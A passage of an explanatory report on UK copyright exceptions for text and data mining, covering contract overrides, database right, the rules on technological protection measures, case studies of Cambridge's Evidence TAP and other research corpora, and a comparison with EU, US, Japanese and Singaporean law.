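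An AI clause may cover several activities, and subsection (5) affects only some of them. If the team downloads papers to its own server and trains a model for non-commercial research, and if training is computational analysis, a clause that forbids the copying is unenforceable. A clause that stops a lecturer from using the papers in an AI teaching tool remains in force. Section 29A covers only research, although Jisc refers to an exception for "non-commercial teaching and research". A ban on pasting papers into a chatbot that stores them also remains in force, at least where this would give other people access to the copies.

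A contract may also stop researchers from publishing a model they have trained. UC Berkeley describes a tool that chemists trained to extract the names and synthesis methods of metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, from papers. Anyone can use the tool and the resulting database, and neither contains the papers. But under one publisher's proposed AI clause, the chemists could not have trained the tool or shared it. In the UK, subsection (5) would probably make the ban on training unenforceable, but it might not do the same for the ban on sharing, because a term about what researchers do with a model does not restrict "the making of a copy" of a paper.

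A contract can forbid something that copyright law allows. Cambridge University Press' *Open access policies*, for example, let people publish what they learn from mining its platform, but only "on a non-commercial basis" unless the law expressly permits more. The Intellectual Property Office told researchers in 2014 that they could commercialise their results, but it was explaining the copyright exception, and individual contracts may not allow this. The hypothetical team wants to release its model under a licence open to businesses, so it should check for terms about outputs as well as mining.

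Other parts of Cambridge University Press's terms are less restrictive. Its *Terms of use* leave users' statutory copyright rights intact, and its *Rights and permissions* page allows anyone with lawful access to mine content for "any non-commercial purpose". An earlier announcement, *Text and data mining on Cambridge Core*, allowed mining for any purpose, so the publisher appears to have narrowed its policy.

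Some publishers also print a rights notice on the papers themselves. STM (2024), the publishers' association, suggests a sentence that reserves all rights "for text and data mining (TDM), Artificial Intelligence (AI) training, and similar technologies". STM wrote it for EU law, which lets owners opt out of some kinds of mining. Section 29A has no opt-out, so a UK researcher who meets its conditions can mine the papers despite the notice.

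Jisc advises universities to try to remove AI clauses, arguing that existing licences already forbid excessive copying and sharing with outsiders. It also points out that a university can't realistically monitor every use, because ordinary PDF readers and web browsers now include AI functions. A clause that makes the university compensate the publisher for its users' behaviour is therefore a serious risk that subsection (5) may not remove. If the publisher insists on a clause, Jisc suggests limiting it to acts that people know could infringe copyright or breach the existing licence. This is a sensible compromise because it doesn't restrict lawful mining.

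### The Cambridge negotiations

Sadiq Jaffer and his colleagues at Cambridge still had to negotiate with publishers despite the exception. They were using AI to find studies for Conservation Evidence, a database of what works in protecting wildlife, and needed abstracts and full papers from many publishers. ai@cam's *Conserving with code* (2025) reports that reaching agreement with some of the larger publishers took three to four months, even with help from the University Library and Jisc. Much of the material was open access under Creative Commons licences.

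Some publishers insisted that the team use an application programming interface (API), a service through which software requests papers directly, and this raised legal and technical problems. The article praises the open access publisher PLOS for its help. It does not name the publishers that caused difficulties or quote their terms, so it is hard to judge whether subsection (5) would have made those terms unenforceable. A Creative Commons licence alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because it permits people to copy a paper but doesn't oblige the publisher to supply papers in bulk.

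An API agreement can also leave researchers worse off than their library's licence does. Subsection (5) applies to a contract that a researcher signs herself, so a term that stops her copying papers she can already read should be unenforceable. But she may promise to pay, to delete her files by a certain date or to keep her model private, and those promises may bind her. If the publisher is American, she may also agree that American law governs the contract.

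The University of California (2024) describes similar pressure in the United States. When a library can't afford a publisher's fee for mining, the publisher may offer the terms directly to a research team, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A UK researcher is in a stronger position only if she knows about the exception before signing.

### Why the database right is a separate obstacle

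A publisher's platform is a database. The Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997 protect a database if its maker has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Database right lasts 15 years, but a substantial new investment can start a new term, so a journal platform that keeps growing may remain protected for much longer.

Anyone who extracts "all or a substantial part" of a database's contents without the owner's consent infringes the database right. A temporary transfer to another computer counts as extraction. Taking small parts repeatedly and systematically can also infringe, so downloading a database in nightly batches of 500 papers may still be unlawful.

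Section 29A is not a defence to infringing the database right, because it provides only that certain copies do not infringe copyright. Section 28 of the same Act confirms that the copyright exceptions leave other rights unaffected. A researcher might try to rely on Schedule 1 to the Regulations, which says that an act does not infringe the database right if an Act of Parliament "specifically authorised" it. That argument is weak, because section 29A removes one legal objection to copying and doesn't authorise it for every purpose.

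For databases made since the end of 2020, UK database right generally exists only if the maker is a UK national or resident, or a company formed and mainly run in the UK. If several companies made the database together, only one has to qualify. An American company that built its platform alone has no UK database right in it. European publishers may keep the rights they already had in older databases.

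In a 2004 dispute over horse-racing data between the British Horseracing Board and the bookmaker William Hill, the EU's highest court held that only money spent on collecting, checking or presenting data counts towards database right, not money spent on creating it. CopyrightUser's *Data scraping or mining copyright protected works* explains that UK courts still follow such pre-Brexit rulings unless the Court of Appeal or Supreme Court departs from them. A publisher that gathers papers from thousands of authors and formats them for searching probably satisfies the 2004 test.

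The Regulations let a lawful user extract insubstantial parts of a database for any purpose, and no contract can prevent this. If a team takes 20,000 papers on one subject from a platform that holds two million, it can argue that 1% is insubstantial. The argument may fail, because a part can also be substantial in quality, for instance if the publisher spent unusually heavily on checking those papers.

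Regulation 20 allows a lawful user to extract a substantial part of a database "for the purpose of illustration for teaching or research", if she has no commercial purpose and indicates the source. If "illustration" applies to research as well as teaching, copying papers for text mining may not qualify. A researcher can argue that "research" stands alone, which would be a more useful rule, but the grammar allows either reading.

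Regulation 20 is unlikely on any reading to cover extracting a publisher's whole collection. It allows people to take "a substantial part" of a database, whereas infringement covers "all or a substantial part", so the drafters apparently excluded taking the whole. The extraction must also be fair dealing, and a court might well think it unfair to take most of a database that the publisher sells. Regulation 20 also does not override contracts, so a publisher could forbid extraction that the regulation would otherwise allow.

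These rules make large-scale mining legally riskier than it would be under section 29A alone. However, no publisher is known to have sued a UK university over non-commercial text mining on this ground, and a licence that expressly allows mining gives the owner's consent.

### The ban on bypassing technical barriers

Under section 296ZA of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, a copyright owner can sue anyone who knowingly gets round an "effective technological measure", such as encryption or an access control. Parliament made an exception for research into cryptography but not for text mining. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a paper can therefore be liable even if section 29A allows her to copy it. Selling or widely distributing a tool designed to get round such measures can be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison.

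An obstacle on a website is an effective technological measure only if it is designed to protect copyright works and controls how people use them. The Court of Appeal added in 2008 that it must prevent or restrict infringement, not merely discourage it, according to the summary in LCCSA's *R v NEIL STANLEY HIGGS*. A password that keeps non-subscribers away from the papers probably qualifies, but a speed limit that exists only to stop the server from crashing may not, because it isn't designed to protect the works.

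A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, may or may not count as a restriction on copying, depending on its use. A publisher has a good argument that it does if it appears after every few downloads to stop bulk copying, but a much weaker one if it only keeps spam out of a search form. LSE tells its researchers not to circumvent technical restrictions and to ask the library to make arrangements with the publisher. That is good advice even where the law is uncertain, given the possible liability.

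Under section 296ZE of the Act, a person can instead complain to the Secretary of State if a technological measure prevents them from using a listed exception. A representative of a group of such people can also complain. The exceptions listed in Schedule 5A include section 29A and regulation 20 of the database rules. The complainant must have lawful access to the work. If no voluntary arrangement exists, the Secretary of State can order the owner to provide a way of using the exception, and the complainant can sue an owner who disobeys.

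The Intellectual Property Office's *Guidance on the technological protection measures (TPMs) complaints process*, updated in July 2026, sets out the steps. The complainant must first try to reach agreement with the owner. The Office acknowledges a complaint within ten working days and, if it is within scope, looks for a voluntary solution. If that fails, the Office publishes the complaint and both sides have 30 working days to comment before the Secretary of State decides. Ministers may consider whether a suitable version is already on sale and whether an order would place a disproportionate burden on business. (The guidance still directs complaints to the Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, a post that the government abolished in 2023.)

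### The 2015 complaint about a CAPTCHA

The only known complaint about text mining came from the Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance (LACA), which represents UK librarians and archivists on copyright. Research Consulting's *Text and data mining in HE and public research* describes it. In 2015 a UK academic tried to mine a publicly accessible website, but its CAPTCHA prevented him from downloading more than a few records at a time. He asked the owner for access through an online form, the only contact he could find, and received no reply.

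LACA spent several days preparing a complaint on his behalf, partly hoping to clarify researchers' rights. It tried to reach the owner again in September and October, without success. In November the Intellectual Property Office replied that the complaint was out of scope, so the Secretary of State never considered whether the CAPTCHA was reasonable.

The Office relied on section 296ZE(9), which excludes from the complaint procedure works "made available to the public on agreed contractual terms" if people can access them at a time and place of their choosing. Users could download records from the website whenever they liked, and the Office treated the site's terms as governing their access. It advised the researcher to ask the owner for permission, which he had already done, although section 29A was meant to make permission unnecessary.

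Online journals fit the same description. Subscribers can open papers where and when they choose, and the university has agreed to the publisher's terms. A university would probably find it difficult to argue that a subscription journal is not available "to the public" because only subscribers can read it, since members of the public can usually subscribe or buy single articles. It might have more success with a free website whose terms appear only in a link at the bottom of the page, because a visitor who never saw the terms has arguably not agreed to them. The Office's 2015 decision doesn't bind a court on that point.

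The procedure could still help with a copy-protected disk or a collection that people can use only in a library's reading room, but it offers nothing for most scientific papers. The result is odd because subsection (5) prevents a publisher from enforcing a contractual ban on mining, yet researchers cannot complain about a technical block on work supplied online under a contract. The Office's guidance tells publishers not to restrict mining unreasonably, but researchers have no official way to make them comply.

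The Intellectual Property Office's *Notices of complaint to the Secretary of State under s296ZE CDPA 1988* (2020) lists only ten complaints between October 2003 and April 2020. Nine concerned computer programs, which the procedure excludes, and the tenth was the 2015 complaint about online works. None qualified for consideration. A further complaint, under a short-lived procedure for personal copies, ended in a voluntary agreement. No later complaint about text mining is known.

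Researchers have little reason to spend days on a complaint that the Office will probably reject, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that publishers rarely block them. In 2016 librarians at LSE and the University of Kent wanted colleagues to keep complaining, since the government would otherwise have no cases to consider. Their advice makes more sense for a campaigning body such as LACA than for a researcher with a deadline.

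### Why publishers limit downloads

Publishers have practical reasons for their limits. If several groups download whole collections at once, the site may slow down for other readers. *Text and data mining in higher education and public research* (Johnson, Fernholz and Fosci, 2016) reports that publishers also said they find it hard to distinguish text miners from people pirating papers on a large scale. Both download thousands of files quickly, and a publisher can't recover the papers once they have leaked. Some publishers rent their platforms from other companies, which set the security controls.

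Researchers accept that servers need protection but object to publishers' methods. Some publishers have used "crawler traps", pages that look like papers to downloading software and block the user's access when opened. French agricultural researchers found that publishers' servers frequently blocked them even when the publishers had agreed to the mining.

Researchers can point to PLOS, which as of 2013 had little trouble with server load from mining. But AI crawlers have grown in number since then, and a smaller publisher may have less capacity. A subscription publisher can also reasonably be more cautious about piracy, which is a minor concern for PLOS because its papers are free to share.

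Slowing downloads protects a server as well as blocking them does, and interferes less with research. Publishers can also ask for notice, as Cambridge University Press does by asking people to contact it before they download a large amount, so that its protection measures don't stop them. When a publisher does block a researcher by mistake, the priority is to restore access quickly. LIBER, the association of European research libraries, proposed in 2019 that publishers should have to do so within 72 hours. It was writing about EU law, but a UK university could ask for the same promise in its licences.

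### The team's subscription papers

The team should first check the library's licences for its 600,000 subscription papers. If a licence is under UK law, the team can disregard a clause that simply forbids mining or training for non-commercial research. If a licence is under foreign law, or restricts what the team may do with its model, the university should get legal advice or renegotiate before the download starts.

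The library should also try to add a clause that expressly permits mining. Subsection (5) gives the university a defence if a publisher tries to enforce a ban, but it doesn't oblige the publisher to keep its website open to software. A clause that allows, say, 20,000 downloads a day would give the university a promise it could enforce. If the clause also covers the database right, the team won't have to rely on regulation 20. Without such a clause, the team should choose papers by subject instead of copying whole platforms.

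The team should tell each publisher when it plans to download papers and should download them at a moderate speed. If a website blocks the downloads, the team should stop and let the library contact the publisher, and shouldn't write software to defeat the block. If the publisher refuses to help, the team can look for the same papers in open repositories or scan the library's printed volumes.

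## How UK researchers have built corpora of papers

Several UK groups have already done parts of what the hypothetical team plans to do. Some relied on section 29A to build or use corpora, and said so. A much larger project at Cambridge says its right to download papers comes mainly from the university's subscriptions and its agreements with publishers. Others have used text already licensed for reuse, which limits what they can study but makes the results easier to share.

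### Researchers who relied on the exception

Ross Mounce, a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge who also worked with London's Natural History Museum, gives one of the clearest accounts of what the exception changed. Before 2014 he downloaded few papers because publishers had blocked him in the past and he "didn't want to get in trouble". After the law changed, he built a corpus of hundreds of thousands of papers on biodiversity, according to the case studies that the consultancy Research Consulting published in 2016. (The case study dates the change to 1 April 2014, two months too early.)

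Mounce's software searched the papers for the numbers that identify individual museum specimens, and he linked these to the museum's catalogue. A single paper may use a thousand specimens, but its authors don't necessarily tell the museum. With these links, Mounce could show the museum how researchers were using each type of specimen, which helped it identify the most valuable parts of its collection.

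Mounce's work is close to the kind of research the government had in mind in 2014, since he wanted facts from the papers and didn't need to pass on the text. It also shows a weakness in the government's economic case, which valued mining by the minutes it saved. Mounce thought an estimate of the time saved would be "silly", because he would never have downloaded 10,000 papers one by one. The case study doesn't name the sources of his papers or say whether he published any of the corpus.

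He called the non-commercial condition "a huge hindrance". He wanted to sell museums a service that would tell them which papers mentioned their specimens, and thought he could have built a start-up around it. Section 29A might not have stopped him selling a list he had already made for research, but a service would have to keep mining new papers, and copying them for that purpose would be commercial.

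Peter Murray-Rust, a retired chemistry professor, started ContentMine, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, in 2014 to take advantage of the exception and make this kind of work easier for others. He had $350,000 from the Shuttleworth Foundation. ContentMine's free software downloads papers, converts them to a common format and searches them for facts. By 2016 its most notable result was an evolutionary tree assembled from published papers on the classification of species. Its website had about 30 active users, and Murray-Rust said two years was too short to expect "massive conclusions". The case study doesn't give the size of any corpus that ContentMine itself kept.

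Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, used ContentMine's tools to look for signs of fabricated data in psychology papers. Elsevier and then Wiley blocked his downloads. He estimated that he spent almost a third of his time in early 2016 on copyright, contract terms and meetings, and he eventually left both publishers out of his study. ContentMine offered him a place in Cambridge, where he expected the UK exception to cover him. He would still have needed lawful access to the papers there, and the publishers could have blocked him again. Although he supported the exception, he doubted that many researchers knew enough law to tell commercial research from non-commercial research.

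The GATE group at the University of Sheffield makes free text-mining software, which people had downloaded about 300,000 times by 2016. The group had been working for more than 15 years by then, so it predates the exception. Mark Greenwood, a member of the group, said the main change was for social media, where many platforms' terms prohibit large-scale processing of users' posts. "With the exception, they can't stop us," he told Research Consulting. He overstated the exception's effect, because platforms can still limit what software downloads.

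Greenwood did not know whether the group could offer a machine-learning model to businesses, or whether partners abroad could make commercial use of research done under the exception. The Intellectual Property Office's 2014 leaflet allows researchers to commercialise their results but does not discuss trained models. Greenwood also complained that nobody had tested the exception in court, and Rosati told the Lords committee the same nine years later.

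### CORE and the limits of its reliance

CORE, which the Open University launched in 2011 with support from Jisc, collects open-access papers from repositories and journals around the world. By 2016 it held 36 million catalogue records and 4 million full texts. It offers the collection to researchers and the public. The University of Sheffield's *TDM on freely available resources* lists CORE as a source for mining.

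In CORE's early years, its founder, Petr Knoth, often had to explain how he knew that a paper was open access. This was difficult to prove for millions of files because papers carried no standard licence label. He also faced formal complaints, some from other academic institutions in Europe, and one took two months of his time. Knoth said such disputes stopped once the exception was in place, and that this had made a "massive difference".

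Research Consulting concluded that the exception had removed the risk of inappropriate copying, which goes further than the Act does. Section 29A may cover copies that CORE makes so that researchers can analyse them, but it does not cover distributing the papers to the public. Even the copying may not be covered if its purpose is to run a search service, which is not in itself research. The exception may have helped CORE mostly by making its critics less inclined to complain.

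Knoth remained unsure about businesses' use of CORE. An Italian company used it to run a search tool for technology, and ResearchResearch, a commercial information service, said that CORE's bulk data had helped its algorithms outperform those of huge publishers. Knoth thought that companies would go ahead whatever the law said, while universities are "not allowed to take risks". His concern was reasonable, and CORE's legal position is stronger when it supplies papers whose licences allow commercial use.

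### How Cambridge collected about 20 million papers

The staff of Conservation Evidence, Cambridge's wildlife database, spent two decades building it by hand. They screened more than 1.5 million papers and summarised more than 8,600 studies, which took an estimated 75 person-years. They could add only a few hundred papers a year. Sadiq Jaffer, Alec Christie and their colleagues wanted to use AI to speed up the work while leaving the final decisions to people.

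ai@cam, the university's AI programme, describes the early stages:

- The team compared the papers that Conservation Evidence had already selected with a broader sample of the literature. Language models grouped them by topic, such as birds or amphibians, which showed that software could recognise relevant papers.
- Small language models then sifted the records of about 250 million papers in the OpenAlex catalogue and picked out 6 million that might be useful.
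- The team wrote software to download the abstracts and PDFs of those papers from publishers and rank them by relevance.
- A large language model applied the human reviewers' criteria to 100,000 papers, and the team compared its decisions with people's.

The collection has since grown well beyond conservation. In February 2025 Anil Madhavapeddy, who leads the work with Jaffer, wrote in *Thoughts on the National Data Library and private research data* that they had spent the past year downloading tens of millions of papers. The project is now called Evidence TAP, short for Traceable Accountable Pipeline, and the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, funds its expansion into other fields. The collection holds around 20 million full texts, according to the project's news page.

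The project's members describe its legal basis in two ways. Madhavapeddy wrote that the downloads were legally possible because the university's subscriptions gave the team a licence to the full texts. ai@cam's article says copyright should have caused no trouble "in theory" because the 1988 Act exempts non-commercial mining. The accounts are compatible, since a subscription can provide the lawful access that section 29A requires. But because the members emphasise their licences more than the exception, the project is weaker evidence than Mounce's corpus of what the exception achieves.

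Madhavapeddy's team also made promises to publishers that section 29A does not require. He reports that the team mostly settled legal questions by talking to publishers one at a time. It agreed not to train generative models directly on the papers and to keep them private for its own research. He considered these terms "fairly reasonable", and they probably restricted the team little, because it uses existing models to sort papers and extract information from them, which the promise about training, as he describes it, does not forbid.

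The hypothetical team could not accept the same terms, because it wants to train a language model. A publisher that controls the server could still ask the team to promise not to train one in return for enabling downloads, even if subsection (5) made that promise unenforceable.

### What slowed the downloads

Even after the team had permission, Cloudflare, a service that filters internet traffic to many publishers' sites, repeatedly interrupted the downloads with CAPTCHAs. Each publisher had to add the project's one internet address to a list of approved users. According to Madhavapeddy, this could take months, and the team couldn't always tell when a publisher had done it.

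Publishers' official interfaces for text mining often supplied incomplete articles. Many, including Elsevier's and Springer's, provided no PDFs, only XML versions in which labels mark the parts of an article. The labelling was inconsistent and the versions lacked diagrams, which in a conservation study might include the graph showing whether a treatment worked.

The team also had to request papers individually because publishers offered few bulk downloads. Each publisher limited download speeds differently. At one paper a second, 20 million papers would take about 230 days of continuous downloading. A team can download from several publishers at once, but then it has to write and maintain software for each of them.

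Free sources also had limits. OpenAlex supplied titles and other details but no abstracts, and some of the biggest publishers did not share theirs freely. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, cut off files after one megabyte. The Internet Archive restricted access to its copies of free papers for licensing reasons. PubMed Central, the American medical archive, offered PDFs through a single server with a speed limit. The team began copying that collection in November 2024 and had almost finished three months later.

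The downloads once set off automatic abuse reports, and the university's network staff disconnected Madhavapeddy's office. He didn't blame them, since the traffic could have come from malicious software. He also sympathised with publishers, whose sites were receiving huge numbers of requests from AI companies' software. Jaffer was more critical when it came to open-access papers. Public grants had paid to make these papers free, he said, "and yet we can't actually go and download it".

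The team later changed its downloader to respect publishers' stated preferences about mining. Section 29A did not require this, because it does not let publishers opt out. The team may have judged that good relations with publishers mattered more than the papers it would lose. However, a review that omits some publishers may miss relevant studies.

### What the Cambridge team found, and what it shares

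*AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* (Jaffer, Morgan and colleagues, October 2025) describes the complete system. It converts papers from different publishers to a common form, screens them in several stages and extracts details of each study. It finds papers by searching for both particular words and similar meanings. People and software together refine the rules for including a study, and a statistical test indicates when further screening is unlikely to find much more.

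The team tested the system against an earlier large review that had taken decades of manual labour. Without human help, the system achieved 97% recall, meaning it found 97 of every 100 relevant studies in the manual review. It also found a significant number of relevant studies that the review had not included, which shows that the review was an imperfect benchmark. This is a strong result, but recall doesn't measure how many irrelevant papers a system lets through.

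In an earlier paper from the same group, *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could retrieve information from evidence that people had already summarised. They found that carefully designed systems performed about as well as human experts when the possible answers were restricted. General-purpose models used without such a design were likely to do poorly and misinform decision-makers. The study did not test open-ended answers, which most chatbot users want. The result supports the value of Conservation Evidence's summaries more directly than the need for 20 million full texts.

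Imperial College London's *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions* lists an unrestricted donation from Tarides, a software company, among that paper's funding. Under the Intellectual Property Office's approach, such a donation should not by itself make the research commercial.

The team keeps the full texts to itself, as it promised the publishers. It runs its models on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send papers to an outside AI company. The Conservation Evidence database remains open to everyone, and ai@cam reported in 2025 that the team would eventually publish its code. Invited testers can also use the Conservation Evidence Copilot, which answers questions from the database and cites the studies. This arrangement fits section 29A well, because the public receives findings and references while the copies stay with the team.

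But some people who need the evidence can't check it in the original papers. In *plan-26-11* (2026), Madhavapeddy reported that DEFRA, the government's environment department, is not covered by the publishing agreements that Jisc negotiates for universities, so it has to negotiate with publishers and pay them separately. Cambridge can't send DEFRA its copies because section 29A forbids the transfer, even for public policy work.

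Evidence TAP also keeps its corpus for longer than the government expected. In 2012 the Intellectual Property Office assumed that researchers would not use the exception to create "an enduring archive", but Evidence TAP is designed to add new research continually. In *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?*, Madhavapeddy proposes databases that remove compromised studies and recalculate their results automatically. A team that deleted its papers after each analysis would have to download many of them again whenever it revised a conclusion. The exception can cover such a project as long as the university keeps its access and the research stays non-commercial.

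### Corpora that rest on other permissions

The Cambridge Law Corpus contains court judgments instead of scientific papers, and its creators did not need section 29A. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) describes 258,146 cases from 53 courts and tribunals, the oldest from the sixteenth century. CourtCorrect, a legal technology company, supplied the cases as Word and PDF files. The researchers converted them to a standard format, using character-recognition software for the PDFs. The corpus holds about 5 gigabytes of text, or 800 million tokens. Legal experts marked the outcomes of 638 cases, which the researchers used to test how well GPT-4 and other models could identify who had won.

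The researchers state that UK judgments are under Crown copyright and that the government licenses them under the Open Government Licence, which allows anyone to reuse them. This permission let them share the corpus as well as analyse it. They still restricted access, because judgments name real people and describe their crimes, debts and divorces. An applicant must work at a university or research institution, and a dean or equivalent must confirm that the research has ethical clearance. Users must also agree to remove data on request and not to try to identify people.

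The Law Corpus and the Conservation Evidence corpus are both closed to the general public, the first because of data protection law and ethics and the second because of publishers' rights. A researcher elsewhere can apply for the Law Corpus's judgments and repeat a published experiment, but has no similar way to obtain Cambridge's 20 million papers.

Text under an open licence could also be hard to obtain. The National Archives runs an official website for judgments, but when Östling and colleagues wrote their paper, the site covered only cases after 2003, prohibited bulk downloads and did not license computational analysis. Section 29A might have overridden the restriction on computational analysis for non-commercial research. The researchers avoided the question by getting the cases from a company.

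The legal basis is harder to establish for the National Centre for Text Mining at the University of Manchester. Its online workbench, Argo, lets researchers combine text-mining tools in a sequence without writing all the software themselves. Johnson and colleagues report that Argo had processed more than 3 million full texts from Europe PubMed Central, 380,000 articles from the archive of the British Medical Journal and 50 million pages from the Biodiversity Heritage Library. They don't say whether the centre relied on the exception, on licences or on the expiry of copyright for each collection. It may have used all three, since the journal's articles date back to 1840.

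### What a corpus of open papers leaves out

Researchers can avoid most negotiations with publishers by using only openly available text, as the makers of several shared corpora have done. How much they lose by doing so varies by field. For *Mining for Species, Locations, Habitats, and Ecosystems from Scientific Papers* (2025), D'Souza, Laubach and colleagues wanted to study invasion biology, the science of species that spread outside their native range. Most of the team worked in Germany, and one member was at University College London. They started with a list of 49,438 papers and searched for each one in ORKG ASK, a search engine with access to more than 8 million publications.

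| Stage | Papers | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as invasion biology | 49,438 | 100% |
| Found in the search engine | 12,636 | 26% |
| Found with full text | 2,834 | 6% |

The full texts averaged 7,667 tokens and the abstracts 235, so a paper with only an abstract supplied about 3% as much text as an average full one. An abstract may name an invasive crab and the country where it arrived, but leave out the sampling sites or the species that the researchers looked for and didn't find. The abstracts went back to 1950 but the full texts only to 1990, so a historian of the field would have only abstracts for the first four decades.

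A team that also searched repositories and publishers' websites would probably find that more than 6% of invasion biology papers are open access. D'Souza and colleagues chose their search engine for convenience, and it didn't have three-quarters of the papers on their list in any form. In the Wellcome Trust's malaria example, 62% of the papers were open access, but they came from an archive with an unusually large share of open papers. The hypothetical team can't use either figure to work out what it would lose by dropping its 600,000 subscription papers, and would have to count the open papers in its own subject.

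D'Souza and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract species, locations, habitats and ecosystems from the abstracts. This took about three days. The model classified 1,740 papers as irrelevant and extracted data from the other 10,896. The researchers had no set of correct answers to measure its accuracy against, so they examined the results by eye. They published the extracted data with the titles, the abstracts and the full text of nearly 2,000 papers.

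The paper by D'Souza and colleagues does not cite a copyright exception or licence as the basis for this. A UK team relying on section 29A could not have published the abstracts without permission. The exception would let a team analyse far more of the literature than D'Souza and colleagues had, but share less of it afterwards.

Missing papers can also distort a literature review without the reader noticing. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. It recommends that researchers search with subscription access, look at where and why a publisher blocked the tool, and check whether older articles or whole publishers are missing from the results. The tools also did not synthesise the literature effectively, which a larger corpus alone would not have fixed.

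### How many researchers use the exception

The fullest study of how researchers used the exception in its early years, from 2016, found that few had used it. The ADBU, a French association of university library directors, commissioned the study from Research Consulting. Johnson and colleagues identified 70 people who might know about text mining in the UK or France, approached 55 and interviewed 25, for about an hour each. They used snowball sampling, in which early interviewees suggest later ones, and asked participants to check the draft case studies.

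Interviewers had trouble finding more than a handful of researchers who mined scholarly papers or wanted to. Most of those who declined an interview said they did not directly mine copyrighted material. The exception had benefited a small number of people in the UK who were already text miners, but it had not led to rapid growth in text mining. Cambridge's head of scholarly communication said most researchers either didn't know about the exception or couldn't see how it would help them. Some researchers were worried about sharing data with partners in Europe.

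The study can't show what proportion of UK researchers used the exception, because the interviewees were recruited through one another's contacts and are not a representative sample. Fewer than ten of the 25 were academics working in the UK, and the others included librarians, French researchers and two officials from the Intellectual Property Office. Research Consulting declared that it advised the Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing company that appears in one of the case studies. But the ADBU had long campaigned for an exception, so it had little to gain from a finding that the UK exception had made only a modest difference.

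Publishers also reported little demand. In a 2015 survey by the Publishers Licensing Society, only 15% had received mining requests, and these publishers granted most of the requests within two weeks. Like Jisc in 2012, Johnson and colleagues think there were few requests partly because many researchers avoided subscription journals.

They found several reasons for the low uptake besides copyright. Researchers needed programming skills, had trouble downloading papers and gained little credit for the work. Universities were also reluctant to test the law. A senior Cambridge librarian, who had dealt with a publisher that demanded a separate licence for each project, said libraries "haven't been brave enough" to go to court.

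From 2012, before it had a copyright exception for mining, France invested €60 million in ISTEX, a national collection of journal archives whose licences allowed mining. Researchers could get millions of documents in a single format, though most dated from before 2010. The UK changed its law sooner but spent much less on supplying the papers, so a British researcher could have a clear right to copy recent papers and still have to collect them from each publisher separately.

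Some of the obstacles reported in 2016 have since shrunk. One interviewee predicted that use would rise once mining software became as easy to use as SPSS, a common statistics program. Researchers can now use written instructions to have a general-purpose language model extract data from thousands of abstracts within days, as D'Souza and colleagues did. More people have probably started to mine papers as a result, though we can't tell from this how many rely on section 29A.

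Getting the papers has not become easier to the same extent, as Madhavapeddy's experience shows. ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era*, based partly on interviews with research organisations, libraries and publishers, found that people working under the EU's research exception were still unsure what "lawful access" meant. Some did not know whether an ordinary subscription was enough.

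## How the rules differ in the EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore

The hypothetical team's German partner must rely on German law, not section 29A, for copies it makes in Germany. German law follows a 2019 EU directive that the UK never adopted. The EU's rules are more generous than the UK's on databases and on work with companies, but less generous to researchers who don't belong to a university or similar body. The United States, Japan and Singapore all allow some copying for commercial purposes, on different terms.

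| | UK: section 29A | EU: Article 3 | EU: Article 4 | US: fair use | Japan: Article 30-4 | Singapore: sections 243–244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Anyone | Research organisations, libraries, museums, archives | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Purpose | Non-commercial research | Scientific research | Any mining | Any, but commercial use counts against the user | Any use not meant for people to enjoy the work | Any computational data analysis |
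| Access condition | Lawful access | Lawful access | Lawful access | No fixed rule, but piracy can count against the user | None stated | Lawful access |
| Opt-out for owners | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Overrides contracts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not expressly | Yes |
| Database right | Not covered | Covered | Covered | No such right | No such right | No such right |
| Keeping copies | No express rule | Yes, securely, including to verify results | As long as the mining requires | Depends on the facts | As far as the purpose requires | No express time limit |
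| Sharing copies | Only with permission | Left to national law | No express right | Depends on the facts | Possible for the same kind of use | To verify results or for joint research |

### The two EU exceptions

Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they have lawful access to, in order to mine them for scientific research. Owners can't opt out or forbid the mining by contract, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine for any purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine or a contract forbids it.

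Both articles define mining as "any automated analytical technique" that analyses digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, concluded that training a language model generally falls within the Article 4 exception. He was advising on a Hungarian web publisher's claim against Google over its Gemini chatbot. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, press release, 2026). He also warned that his views on such matters were sometimes provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

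The Advocate General attached conditions, which *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises. Developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, or get round technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. The court has yet to give judgment and need not follow him. A university relying on Article 3 could borrow his reasoning because the definition is the same. The opinion helps less in interpreting section 29A, which refers to "computational analysis" and not to generating information.

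### Where the UK rule is wider and where it is narrower

Section 29A is wider than Article 3 because it doesn't require the user to belong to an institution. An amateur historian in Leeds can mine old journals if she has lawful access and no commercial purpose. If she lived in the EU, Article 3 would not cover her. She could use Article 4, but would have to leave out every journal whose publisher had opted out. Some EU countries go further than the directive requires. Germany's research exception, for example, also covers individuals doing non-commercial research.

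Companies can use section 29A only for non-commercial research, and they do little of that. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's Article 4, so a British business that wants to mine papers for a product normally needs a licence, even if the publisher has never objected to mining.

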